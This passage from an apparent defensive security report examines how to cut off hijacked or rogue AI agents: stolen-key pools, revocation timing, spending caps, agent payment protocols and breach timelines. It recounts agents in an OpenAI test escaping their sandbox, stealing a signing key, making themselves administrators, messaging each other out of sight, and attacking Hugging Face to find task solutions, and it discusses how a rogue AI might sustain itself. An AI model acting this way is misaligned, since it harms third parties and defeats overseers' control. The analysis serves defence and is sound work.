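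Each account can also have a spending cap. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a case in which stolen access to Claude 3 Opus, an older and expensive model, cost victims close to $100,000 a day, or about $69 a minute. If the office assistant normally uses $20 of model time a day, a daily cap of $50 would stop theft at that rate within a minute.

Spending caps have several weaknesses. Some budgets only send a warning when spending reaches the limit, and a budget that relies on billing records may react hours late. Attackers also spread their calls across a cloud provider's regions, so a cap has to cover total spending across all of them. A daily cap of $50 still allows $1,500 of theft over a month. A hijacker could also use up the cap deliberately to stop the agent, though if each agent has its own account, the others keep running.

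A cap on model spending doesn't limit what the agent does with its other credentials. Fifty dollars could buy enough calls to a cheap model to search an entire mailbox.

The equivalent for rented machines is a limit on their number and type. An office assistant doesn't need graphics processors, so its account could be barred from renting them. The limit has to be set from the central account, because an attacker with administrator rights, like the one in the Sysdig case, could remove one set in the agent's own account.

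### Stolen keys that pay for the search for more

Revoking an API key stops an attacker only until they switch to another, and software can make the switch. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a fraudster whose AI assistant rotated stolen API keys.

Amazon found a larger operation built around replacement. It involved ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. The FBI says ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to those of outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

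In *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), Moses reports on records that Amazon's honeypots captured from 3 October to 5 November 2026. A honeypot is a decoy system that records what attackers do. Some of the honeypots imitated services that provide access to language models, and ARTEX agents sent them requests containing the agents' working notes on their campaigns.

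According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, agents in the most prominent campaign stole credentials for AI models on a large scale. They tested each stolen key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to run the model calls needed to look for more keys. Amazon describes the operation as self-sustaining.

Amazon has moderate confidence that the attackers were separate groups linked to China, based partly on the language of their instructions and their time-zone settings. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*, Amazon also has only moderate confidence that the software was ARTEX, and it could not verify results that the agents claimed on systems it did not monitor.

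The records are good evidence that the attackers organised their work around stolen model access, but much weaker evidence for the claim about self-funding, that the stolen keys covered the full cost. Agents and their operators wrote the text in the records, and language models sometimes report successes that didn't happen. Not all of the hundreds of targets named in the records were victims. The honeypots captured only agents that happened to call them. The dates are when Amazon captured the requests, so the campaigns may have started earlier and continued afterwards.

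### Ten seconds from theft to first use

A smaller study, *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026) by the security researcher hrbrmstr, measured how soon thieves try a stolen key. It used honeypots containing decoy AWS credentials that raised an alarm when anyone tried to use them.

On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of decoy AWS credentials. Ten seconds after they were issued, it made 19 calls to Amazon's cheapest text model on Bedrock. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another decoy credential and called the same model, also ten seconds after the credential was issued. AWS refused every Bedrock call because the decoys carried a rule that denied all requests.

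hrbrmstr offers three explanations. The thieves may have been testing keys before selling them, looking for free model access, or finding out what else the credentials allowed. The refusals make it impossible to tell which. The ten-second interval also appeared only twice, and hrbrmstr can't say whether one person or several ran the machines. But the intruder in Clubic's report also tested decoy cloud credentials within ten seconds, so the speed is probably not peculiar to one group.

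No administrator can revoke a key within ten seconds of learning that it was stolen, so revocation can't prevent the first use of a stolen key and can only shorten the use that follows. However, the thief's test call can reveal the theft. A provider could limit a key after its first call from an unfamiliar address until the owner confirms the call. Use of a decoy key is stronger evidence of theft, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one.

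### What the campaigns show about a rogue AI

Human criminals ran the ARTEX campaigns. They told the agents which countries to work through and in what order, to prefer company systems to personal projects, and to avoid targets in mainland China. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) says that known hacking groups used the tool to speed up work they were already doing. The FBI says ARTEX needs little human involvement once someone has set the objective.

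The campaigns do support part of the concern about a rogue AI without weights of its own. The agents worked through other companies' models, and a program could give them a new key when an old one failed. Their plans also did not depend on any one model. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains that ARTEX records its goals, steps and findings in a database, which a planning agent reads to decide what to do next, so the work can resume with another key or another model.

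But someone also had to run the server that held the database, keep it connected, and decide to continue the campaign. The Amazon records don't show agents doing any of this against the wishes of the people in charge. A rogue AI would have to replace the server as well as the key, and it would have no human to restart it if both failed at once.

AI agents have shared credentials without criminals directing them. ID Tech Wire's *AI Update* (2026) summarises an investigation into OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test in July 2026. One agent passed working credentials to others through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 agents joined the attack. Because the agents ran as part of OpenAI's test, they did not need stolen keys to run their models. The two cases show different abilities that a rogue AI would need to survive on its own,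 but neither shows an AI using both.

### When revocation wins

A self-funding operation shrinks if each stolen key stops working before it has paid for the discovery of another. Let *r* be the number of new working keys that the agents find per hour of searching with one key, and *L* the average number of hours a key lasts once they start using it. Each key then leads to this many replacements:

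*R* = *r* × *L*

The pool shrinks if *R* is below 1 and grows if *R* is above 1. Epidemiologists use a similar threshold to judge whether an outbreak will spread.

Suppose the agents find one new key for every six hours of searching with an old one, and begin with 30 keys.

| Average time a key lasts | Replacements per key | Keys left after three rounds of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.33 | About 1 |
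| 4 hours | 0.67 | About 9 |
| 6 hours | 1 | 30 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 240 |

In this example, defenders win if they cut off keys in less than six hours on average. Spending caps have the same effect as fast revocation. If the search uses $5 of model time an hour, finding a new key costs $30, and a key with $20 left under its cap runs out after four hours even if nobody notices the theft.

A few long-lived keys can keep the pool growing even if most keys are revoked quickly. If nine keys out of ten last one hour and the tenth lasts 100 hours, the average lifetime is 10.9 hours and the pool grows. The agents in Amazon's records graded keys by whether they worked and what they could reach, so the agents could probably also learn which keys tended to last. Fast revocation by most providers therefore does little if one provider, or a minority of careless customers, leaves keys active for days.

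Some keys keep working much longer than that. In a 2024 test reported in SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. AWS warned Permiso the same day but took five weeks to restrict the key, compared with 67 seconds in Hercz's test the year before. Attackers tried the key within minutes. Heavy use began about 40 days after the leak, when they ran more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Permiso left the key active on purpose, but GitGuardian's retests suggest that many owners leave leaked keys active through neglect.

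A stockpile of keys also delays the effect of revocation. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines whose operator claimed, on a control panel, to have 3,811 different AWS keys. If all of them worked, and the operator used one at a time and lost each after an hour, they would last 159 days without any new thefts. The claim is doubtful, because the same panel showed more installations in the past day (95,700) than in total (17,700). But with any large stockpile, defenders need to find and revoke keys before anyone uses them, and automatic scanning for leaked keys helps them do that.

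Attackers don't need keys if they use model servers that owners have left open to the internet. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) describes an attacker who ran an AI agent on such a server, without the owner's knowledge, to attack someone else. Providers have no key to revoke in this case, so the owner has to close the server. Attackers can then move to another open server, and they find new ones quickly. According to Clubic, half of AWS's new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier.

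The formula also assumes that the operation gets all its keys by stealing them itself. If someone supplies *s* extra keys an hour, and *R* is below 1, the pool settles at *s* × *L* / (1 − *R*) instead of emptying. With one extra key an hour and the four-hour lifetime above, the pool would settle at about 12 keys. Criminals can get extra keys by buying stolen ones or by opening model accounts under false names, and a rogue AI could do the same if it had a way to pay.

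## Cutting off payments

A hijacker who loses a stolen key or a rented server can buy another as long as the agent can still pay. Suppose the office assistant has placed two fraudulent orders by 10:10, when the administrator blocks the company card behind its purchasing account. The block prevents a third order but doesn't refund the first two. Recovering that money involves other companies and rules, and is sometimes impossible.

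### Authorisation and settlement

Most payments have two stages. In authorisation, the payer's bank or wallet approves the payment. In settlement, the money reaches the recipient's side. A block stops payments that the bank or wallet has not yet approved, and occasionally one that has been approved but not settled. After settlement, the payer gets the money back only if someone returns it.

**Cards.** The shop's request goes through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it in a second or two. An approved payment usually settles one to three working days later. The issuer can block the card almost at once, and many issuers let the company do so in an app, but the shop can still collect a payment approved before the block. To recover the money, the company disputes the payment and the issuer reclaims the money from the shop's bank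 (a chargeback). Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days for fraud disputes. The shop may object that the company's own agent placed the order with a valid credential.

**Bank transfers.** US banks exchange ordinary transfers in batches through a network called ACH, and the transfers settle the same day or within two banking days. The company can cancel a transfer that its bank hasn't yet sent. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows reversals within five banking days of settlement, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong amount. In a fraud case, the company's bank usually has to ask the recipient's bank to return the money, and that bank may refuse or find the account empty.

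A hijacker who has copied the company's account details might debit the account directly. A bank generally has only two banking days to return an unauthorised debit from a business account, compared with 60 days for a consumer's. A company that checks its account once a week will often notice the debit too late for the bank to return it.

**Instant payments.** The Federal Reserve's FedNow service moves money between US banks in seconds at any hour, and its rules make each payment final. EU law requires instant payments in euros to arrive within ten seconds. The payer's bank can ask for a return, but the recipient or the recipient's bank usually has to agree. Some countries add a right to a refund. UK banks must refund many fraud victims up to £85,000, but the scheme covers only consumers, charities and very small firms.

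**Stablecoins** are digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually dollars. They move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and a confirmed transfer can't be reversed. Whoever has a wallet's private key can spend its tokens, and no issuer can revoke that key. If a thief copies the key, the operator has to move the remaining tokens to a new wallet before the thief takes them.

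Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens at a particular address. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements. Circle mostly reserves freezes for legal orders and security threats, so a victim may need to involve the police or a court first. A freeze affects only the tokens still at that address, and software can forward them in seconds or exchange them for a currency such as ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

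The documented times in the following table come from network rules and law. The estimates are rough and assume the operator already knows whom to contact.

| Payment | Who can block the next one | Documented times | Estimated times | Can settled money return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The issuer, often through the company's app | Fraud disputes: generally 120 days | Block: seconds to minutes. Settlement: 1–3 working days | Often, through a chargeback |
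| US bank transfer (ACH) | The company's bank | Settlement: same day to 2 banking days. Reversal of errors: 5 banking days | Cancelling an unsent transfer: minutes to hours | Sometimes |
| Instant payment | The company's bank | Arrival in the EU: 10 seconds | Block: minutes | Rarely, unless the recipient agrees |
| Stablecoin | The wallet's holder, or the issuer by a freeze | No standard deadline for a freeze | Transfer: seconds to minutes. Freeze: hours to days | Only if the issuer freezes it in time |

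### Google's signed mandates

Several companies launched payment schemes in 2025 that let an agent pay without having a full card number. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that September with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 relies on mandates, signed statements of what a user allows an agent to buy.

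Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that the agent completes while the user is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how they work:

1. The user approves an "open" mandate on a screen that no language model controls. It lists the limits on the purchase and names the agent's public key.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout, one for the goods and one for the payment.
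4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other payment method, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the mandate for the goods.
5. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.

The user can limit the merchants, items, dates, amount per payment and total budget. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent may spend at most $200 on one pair of limited-edition sneakers, which cost $199, from one merchant within an hour.

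A hijacked agent with this mandate couldn't buy a laptop or pay a stranger. But the documentation defines no limit on the delivery address, so the hijacker could have the sneakers sent elsewhere unless the merchant checks the address or someone adds a limit. If the user had limited only the merchant and the amount, the agent could spend the $200 on anything the merchant sells, including gift cards.

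*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rates eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. In one of the eight, an attacker plants false information before anyone signs, so the signatures are valid but authorise a purchase the user didn't want. The ratings assume the deployment has no defences of its own. The researchers built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2.

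Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, which will continue the work.

### Other payment schemes for agents

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) works with merchants' existing payment systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACP's tokens expire and are valid only for a particular amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. A copied token would therefore be of little use to a thief at another merchant.

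Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify that a visiting agent is one Visa recognises. The protocol only identifies agents, so any spending limit has to come from the card. Mastercard's agent tokens replace the card number, and each token is tied to a particular agent and to rules the cardholder has approved. The issuer can disable a token without replacing the card.

With x402, an agent pays for web services directly, usually in stablecoins. The server answers a request with its price and code 402, which means "payment required". The agent repeats the request with a signed payment, which the server or an outside processor checks and settles. Jiang and colleagues cite x402's reported figure of more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period.

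| Scheme | What it limits | Who can cut it off | What a hijacked agent could still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Merchant, items, amount, total and dates, as the user chooses | The credential provider or card issuer | Anything within the user's limits |
| ACP | Amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry | The payment provider that issued the token | The goods in that checkout, and more if it can get another token |
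| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | No spending limit of its own | Visa or the merchant, by refusing the agent, or the card issuer | Anything the card allows |
| Mastercard's agent tokens | The agent and the cardholder's rules | The card issuer or Mastercard | Anything within those rules |
| x402 | The amount and recipient of each payment | The wallet's holder, or the stablecoin issuer by a freeze | Any service that accepts x402, until the wallet is empty |

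x402 probably suits a rogue AI best, because it sells data and computing services to software without requiring a card or a person at the checkout. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping little money in the agent's wallet.

AP2's main specification doesn't describe how a user can withdraw an open mandate early. It recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. An hour is enough for a planned purchase, but an agent waiting for a price to fall might need a mandate that lasts for weeks. If the agent were hijacked during that time, the operator would depend on the credential provider or card issuer to refuse payment.

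### A $200 mandate presented twice

A hijacker could try to make an agent use AP2's $200 mandate for two $199 purchases at the same moment. There are two ways to attempt this, and each needs its own defence.

The agent might present the same closed mandate twice, so the service that checks mandates has to record each one it accepts and reject any repeats.

The agent might instead fill a second basket and sign a new closed mandate for it. Each closed mandate is new and for less than $200, so a single-use check accepts both. The service can refuse the second purchase only if it keeps a running total of spending under the open mandate.

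Even a running total fails if the service checks it and updates it in separate steps. Suppose two of the credential provider's servers handle the purchases:

| Moment | Separate check and update | One indivisible step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server A reads the total: $0 | Server A checks the limit and raises the total to $199 |
| 2 | Server B reads the total: $0 | Server B finds that the total would reach $398, and refuses |
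| 3 | Server A approves $199 | |
| 4 | Server B approves $199 | |
| Total spent | $398 | $199 |

The step on the right is called atomic, because no other request can come between the check and the update:

```
in one atomic step:
    if this mandate is unused and spent + amount <= 200:
        mark this mandate as used
        spent = spent + amount
        approve
    else:
        refuse
```

All the servers have to share one record. If two credential providers accepted the same open mandate and kept separate totals, the agent could spend up to $200 through each.

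To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it is told that the merchant or provider rejected the previous one. This works for an honest agent that retries after a network error, but a hijacked agent can ignore the rule. It is odd that this protection depends on the agent's behaviour, since the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

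AP2's optional budget limit requires a running total. The documentation tells the service to add each amount to the total after approving it, but the rule doesn't require the update to be atomic. The sneaker example limits each payment but sets no budget, so it doesn't require a running total.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A service that read the sneaker mandate's limit of 20000 as dollars would allow purchases up to $20,000.

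### Testing single use

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay tested a defence against repeated mandates. They placed a checking service between simulated agents and a mock merchant. For each request, the service verifies the mandate's signature and age, then compares a fingerprint of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the one in the signed mandate. Finally, it records the mandate's unique number in an atomic step and refuses the request if that number was already recorded.

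The full system stopped all of the attacks without refusing any legitimate requests, while a comparison system that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. Used alone, the single-use rule stopped only repeats of the same purchase, and the fingerprint stopped only mandates redirected to another task or merchant. At 10,000 requests a second, a check took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent verifying the signature.

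The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks targeted exactly the two checks that the comparison system lacked. The test also predates version 0.2 of AP2, which added defences against replay. It is mainly useful for showing that the checks add little overhead.

The researchers also conclude that the memory needed depends on peak load and not on the total number of transactions. Memory use stopped growing in their test, but the test lasted only ten seconds, so it could create at most 100,000 records. At the same rate, a service that stored each number for a minute would hold 600,000 records and need about 72 megabytes, which is more than the 12 they measured but still very little.

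Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a harmful purchase if a manipulated agent obtains a valid mandate for it. The system also keeps no running total of spending, so it would accept two newly signed $199 mandates if each matched its own purchase.

Jiang and colleagues looked for similar gaps in AP2, ACP, x402 and MPP. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated rule, and assumed that the agent might misuse anything it had. Of the 86 cases, 46 were known or test cases that they reproduced, and 40 were inconsistencies that nobody had documented. They confirmed ten representative findings with demonstrations or other practical checks, so not all 40 are proven ways to steal money.

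Repeated payment messages can also harm the seller. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes a server that receives one payment on the blockchain but provides its service several times, because it treats each copy of the payment message as new. Ordinary software can trigger this by retrying a request, and a hijacked agent could do it deliberately to get more computing time from a small balance. The server can prevent this by atomically recording which payment bought which service before providing anything.

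### Reserving money before paying

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the money aside before the agent receives permission to pay. The agent can propose a payment but has no direct access to the bank account or wallet. Separate software checks the proposal against the agent's limits and reserves the amount in one indivisible step. It then issues a credential that expires within seconds or minutes and works only once, for that exact payment. The software that submits the payment checks the details again, so a changed bank account number makes the credential invalid.

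In the paper's example, two $4,000 requests arrive together when the agent has $5,000 of its monthly limit left. The system reserves money for one and refuses the other. If the connection fails when the software may already have submitted a payment, the software has to find out whether the payment went through before trying again, since a second attempt could pay twice.

The design addresses the weakness in the AP2 rule because the total doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. However, the paper reports no tests, and its authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that offers the system. The design also doesn't remove some risks, including a hijacked agent that can still use its key and a final payment that someone was tricked into approving.

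In the example, the agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month with approved cloud providers without asking anyone. A rogue AI that hijacked it could rent servers without exceeding these limits.

### Prepaid limits and later freezes

A prepaid limit is money set aside for the agent, with no way for it to draw more. A freeze blocks the agent's account or wallet after someone notices a hijack. When payments are final, the most an operator can lose is:

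loss = the smaller of (money available) and (spending rate × cut-off time)

Suppose a hijacked agent spends $50 a minute through instant payments. The table compares an operator that relies only on a freeze with one that also gives the agent a prepaid balance of $200.

| Cut-off time | Loss with a freeze only | Loss with a $200 balance as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | $100 | $100 |
| 85 minutes | $4,250 | $200 |
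| 1 day | $72,000 | $200 |

The prepaid balance runs out after four minutes, so the limit reduces the loss whenever the freeze takes longer than that, such as when detection is slow.

A spending limit has to apply to the agent's total spending. A limit of $200 per payment still lets the agent make any number of $200 payments. Automatic top-ups have the same effect, because they refill the balance as the agent spends it.

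Prepaid limits also delay ordinary work. If the office needs a $900 printer, the assistant has to wait for someone to approve it. A reasonable arrangement would give the assistant a small balance for routine supplies and require a person's approval for larger orders and new recipients.

Freezes are still necessary because an agent may be able to spend beyond its prepaid balance, for example through a supplier account that lets the company pay later. They also protect whatever the hijacker hasn't yet spent.

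An operator that expects to detect hijackings slowly should also choose a payment method with a long dispute period. A company that finds a fraudulent card payment on its monthly statement can usually still dispute it, but by then an instant payment or stablecoin transfer would probably be unrecoverable. A card with a low total limit is therefore safer for an agent than a well-funded stablecoin wallet, although chargebacks take time and don't always succeed.

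Even when a payment can't be reversed, the seller may be able to cancel what the agent bought. A shop can hold a parcel it hasn't shipped, and a hosting company can shut down a server paid for with stablecoins. If a rogue AI bought that server to keep itself running, contacting the host may matter more than recovering the payment.

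## Response times in breaches of machine credentials

The office assistant's cut-off time of 85 minutes is an illustration. In breaches that companies have disclosed, stolen machine credentials often kept working for a week or more after the first misuse, while the fastest attackers needed only minutes to do damage.

For each case, the table gives when the credential became available to an unauthorized person, when the misuse began, when the owner noticed, when someone revoked the credential, and any leftovers. Leftovers are stolen copies, overlooked credentials or other ways in that could still cause trouble after the revocation. The cut-off time runs from the first misuse to the revocation. A dash means that the accounts cited below give no date.

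| Case | Exposed | First misuse | Noticed | Revoked | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | October | 14 November | 23 November | 24 November | These credentials were themselves left over from an earlier rotation |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025: Salesforce tokens | – | 8 August | By 20 August | 20 August | Customers' keys and passwords in the stolen records |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025: email tokens | – | 9 August | By 28 August | About 28 August | Possibly other tokens stored with Drift |
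| OpenAI, 2026: shared login | OpenAI gave it to the agents | 26 June | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July | 5 July | A route that needed no login |
| OpenAI, 2026: signing key | 13 July | 13 July | 19 July | From 19 July | Copies of the key in the server's own storage |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Before 10 July | 10 July | By 16 July | By 20 July | Copies in an outside storage account |
| Barracuda, 2026 | – | – | 44 hours after the start | – | – |
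| Microsoft's five-minute case, 2026 | Already public | Within five minutes of the search | – | – | – |

In most of these cases, a thief used a copied credential instead of steering an agent, and nobody had hijacked the OpenAI agents. But like the operator of a hijacked agent, the owners had to notice the misuse, decide to act and find every credential that needed revoking.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is Salesloft's chat tool for company websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, and Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a thief used these tokens to export records from 8 August 2025, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for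 Drift on 20 August, about 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last.

The revocation was thorough. It included the refresh tokens, so the thief couldn't use them to get new access tokens, and Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. Revoking every token interrupted service for customers whose records the thief may never have touched, but this was reasonable when nobody knew how far the theft had spread.

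However, Salesforce could only revoke tokens for its own service. On 26 August, Google's researchers reported, based on what Salesloft had told them, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later they corrected this. The thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection about 19 days after the misuse. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

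An operator whose agent holds tokens from several issuers could easily make the same mistake, because the first alert usually comes from one service. The operator might revoke only that service's tokens and investigate the others later. If the thief took the tokens from the place where the agent stores them all, the operator should revoke them all at once.

Revoking the tokens also did not disable any credentials contained in the stolen records. Larsen and colleagues believe that the thief mainly wanted credentials, and they saw the thief search the records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Each customer then had to search its own records for secrets and revoke them with whoever had issued them. The stolen tokens had put a second, larger set of credentials at risk, and how quickly those were revoked depended on hundreds of separate decisions by people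 who might not know that the secrets were there.

If Salesforce had accepted each token only from Drift's own servers, this simple restriction might have stopped some of the theft before anyone noticed it. Some of the thief's addresses were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and Salesforce would have refused requests from them on the first day.

### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

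An older case shows that replacing only some of the exposed credentials may do little good. In October 2023, an intruder broke into the support system of Okta, which provides Cloudflare's logins, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare noticed the attack that month and replaced all but four of the thousands of exposed credentials. It explained in February 2024 that it had missed one access token and three service accounts because its staff wrongly believed that nobody used them.

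The intruder began using the stolen machine credentials on 14 November. Cloudflare noticed on 23 November and ended the access a day later. By then the intruder had reached the company's internal wiki, its bug tracker and the system that holds its source code. Cloudflare could no longer be sure which production credentials were safe, so it replaced more than 5,000 of them, including many that the intruder had probably never seen.

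Rotating 99% of the exposed credentials doesn't remove 99% of the risk, since an intruder who holds them all can try each one until one works. The staff were also wrong to skip these four for being unused. Unused credentials are the easiest to revoke because no program will break.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were still trying to complete the tasks OpenAI had set them, not following an outsider's instructions. They attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the solutions.

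OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a mixture of credentials, only one of which OpenAI had meant the agents to have.

| Credential | How the agents got it | Who could end it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared login to OpenAI's internal package server, which supplies software to test machines | OpenAI supplied it | OpenAI | 5 July |
| Hugging Face users' tokens | They were public, 14 of them in one dataset on Hugging Face's own site | Hugging Face or the users | – |
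| Hugging Face's own credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code and chat | The agents took them from Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July | Hugging Face | – |
| A customer's login at an unnamed storage company | It was public | The storage company or the customer | – |
| The key that signs administrator tokens for the package server | The agents took it on 13 July | OpenAI | From 19 July |

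By 20 July, Hugging Face had replaced at least two of the credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files. If those two were first misused on 10 July, when an agent first tested the public user tokens, they were cut off within ten days. Automatic scanning might have prevented that first step. GitHub revokes its own tokens when they appear in public repositories, and if a host had done the same for tokens in public datasets, the agents' 14 tokens would not have worked.

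### Three chances to stop the agents earlier

OpenAI had internal warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents used the shared login to gain administrator rights on that server. An alert followed the next day. The responders traced it to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

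The server then broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July. A new alert the next day led the responders to an administrator account that an agent had created, and they took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials that day. The monitoring had raised an alert within about a day of the takeover, and the revocation took hours once the staff understood what had happened. The eight days in between passed because the staff, not knowing how much access the agents had gained, had decided to let the test continue. This mistake is easy to make with an AI agent, because odd behaviour during an authorised task looks like part of the task.

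OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that by the next day, agents had found another way to leave each other messages on the package server, this time without a login. Revoking credentials could not have closed this route.

On 13 July, the agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its administrator tokens. This is worse than stealing a token, because whoever has the key can create as many valid tokens as they like. The owner has to replace the key and every token it has signed. OpenAI didn't know about the theft yet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found copies of the key that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and made themselves administrators again. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because they could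 create new access at any time.

The alert that led to the full response came that day. In the first hours of 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

Finding all the agents took longer than cutting off their accounts. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI needed nine days from the first containment to find the last version, even though a model developer controls its own models far more closely than an ordinary company controls its agents. An operator therefore needs a list of its running agents as well as a list of their credentials.

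### Why OpenAI asked for revocations already made

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were investigating what seemed to be a separate problem on their own package server. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files that the agents had saved at the outside storage company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack on its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account during its investigation. Willison, who reconstructed the dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, says this exchange was when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

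For four days, Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had stolen but couldn't stop the agents, and OpenAI, which could stop them, didn't know that they had attacked anyone else. The agents kept working during those days and broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

Sharing the technical details of the attack sooner might have closed this gap. If Hugging Face had sent the server name and the storage account to the companies they pointed to as soon as it found them, OpenAI might have recognised its own server. Verifiable agent identity would probably not have closed the gap, because the agents were using other people's tokens.

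### What carries over to hijacked agents

The OpenAI case is a poor basis for forecasts. The main model was an internal prototype trained to be unusually persistent, and it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Hundreds of agents also shared what they found, whereas an office assistant steered by a poisoned email would be a single agent with a weaker starting position.

In another way, a hijack could be harder to stop. OpenAI owned the models, the test machines and the package server, so it could switch everything off without asking anyone. It also faced no human opponent who might notice a revocation and change tactics.

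The division of work between the companies carries over to hijacked agents. The operator controls the agent, while other companies control most of the accounts it reaches. Neither can fully cut off the agent's access alone, and either may be the first to notice the hijacking.

In a smaller case that autumn, the agent's operator noticed the breach before the victim did. A researcher was testing an agent built with ARTEX, the framework in Amazon's honeypot records, when the agent left its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS, which sells login software to developers. It got in with a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* reports that the application's monitoring raised no alarm and that WorkOS admitted it had been slow to detect the intrusion. The researcher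 came forward, which a criminal would not have done, and deleted the data. WorkOS then replaced the credentials for connected services and took its internal tools off the internet.

### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's post *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes the fastest of these thefts. An AI agent searched GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in, found one, signed in as the application and began taking data from the victim's key vault within five minutes of starting the search. Some of its requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. Help Net Security reports that the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

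Accounts differ on which software the agent ran on, though this doesn't affect the reported speed. Help Net Security names ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. More importantly, Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that the five minutes describe a single observed case, not the average of the attacks that Microsoft studied.

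No administrator is likely to notice a theft, decide what to do and revoke a secret in five minutes. But the secret was already public when the agent began its search, which is when the five minutes started. Many leaked secrets stay valid for years, so the owner may have had far longer to revoke it. Microsoft and GitGuardian both advise owners to revoke or replace any secret that has been public, without waiting for evidence of abuse. Owners who follow this advice avoid the slowest part of the response, which is noticing the attack, because they can act as soon as they notice the leak.

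If the application had no need to read the vault, narrower permissions would have protected the contents as well.

### Other fast attacks

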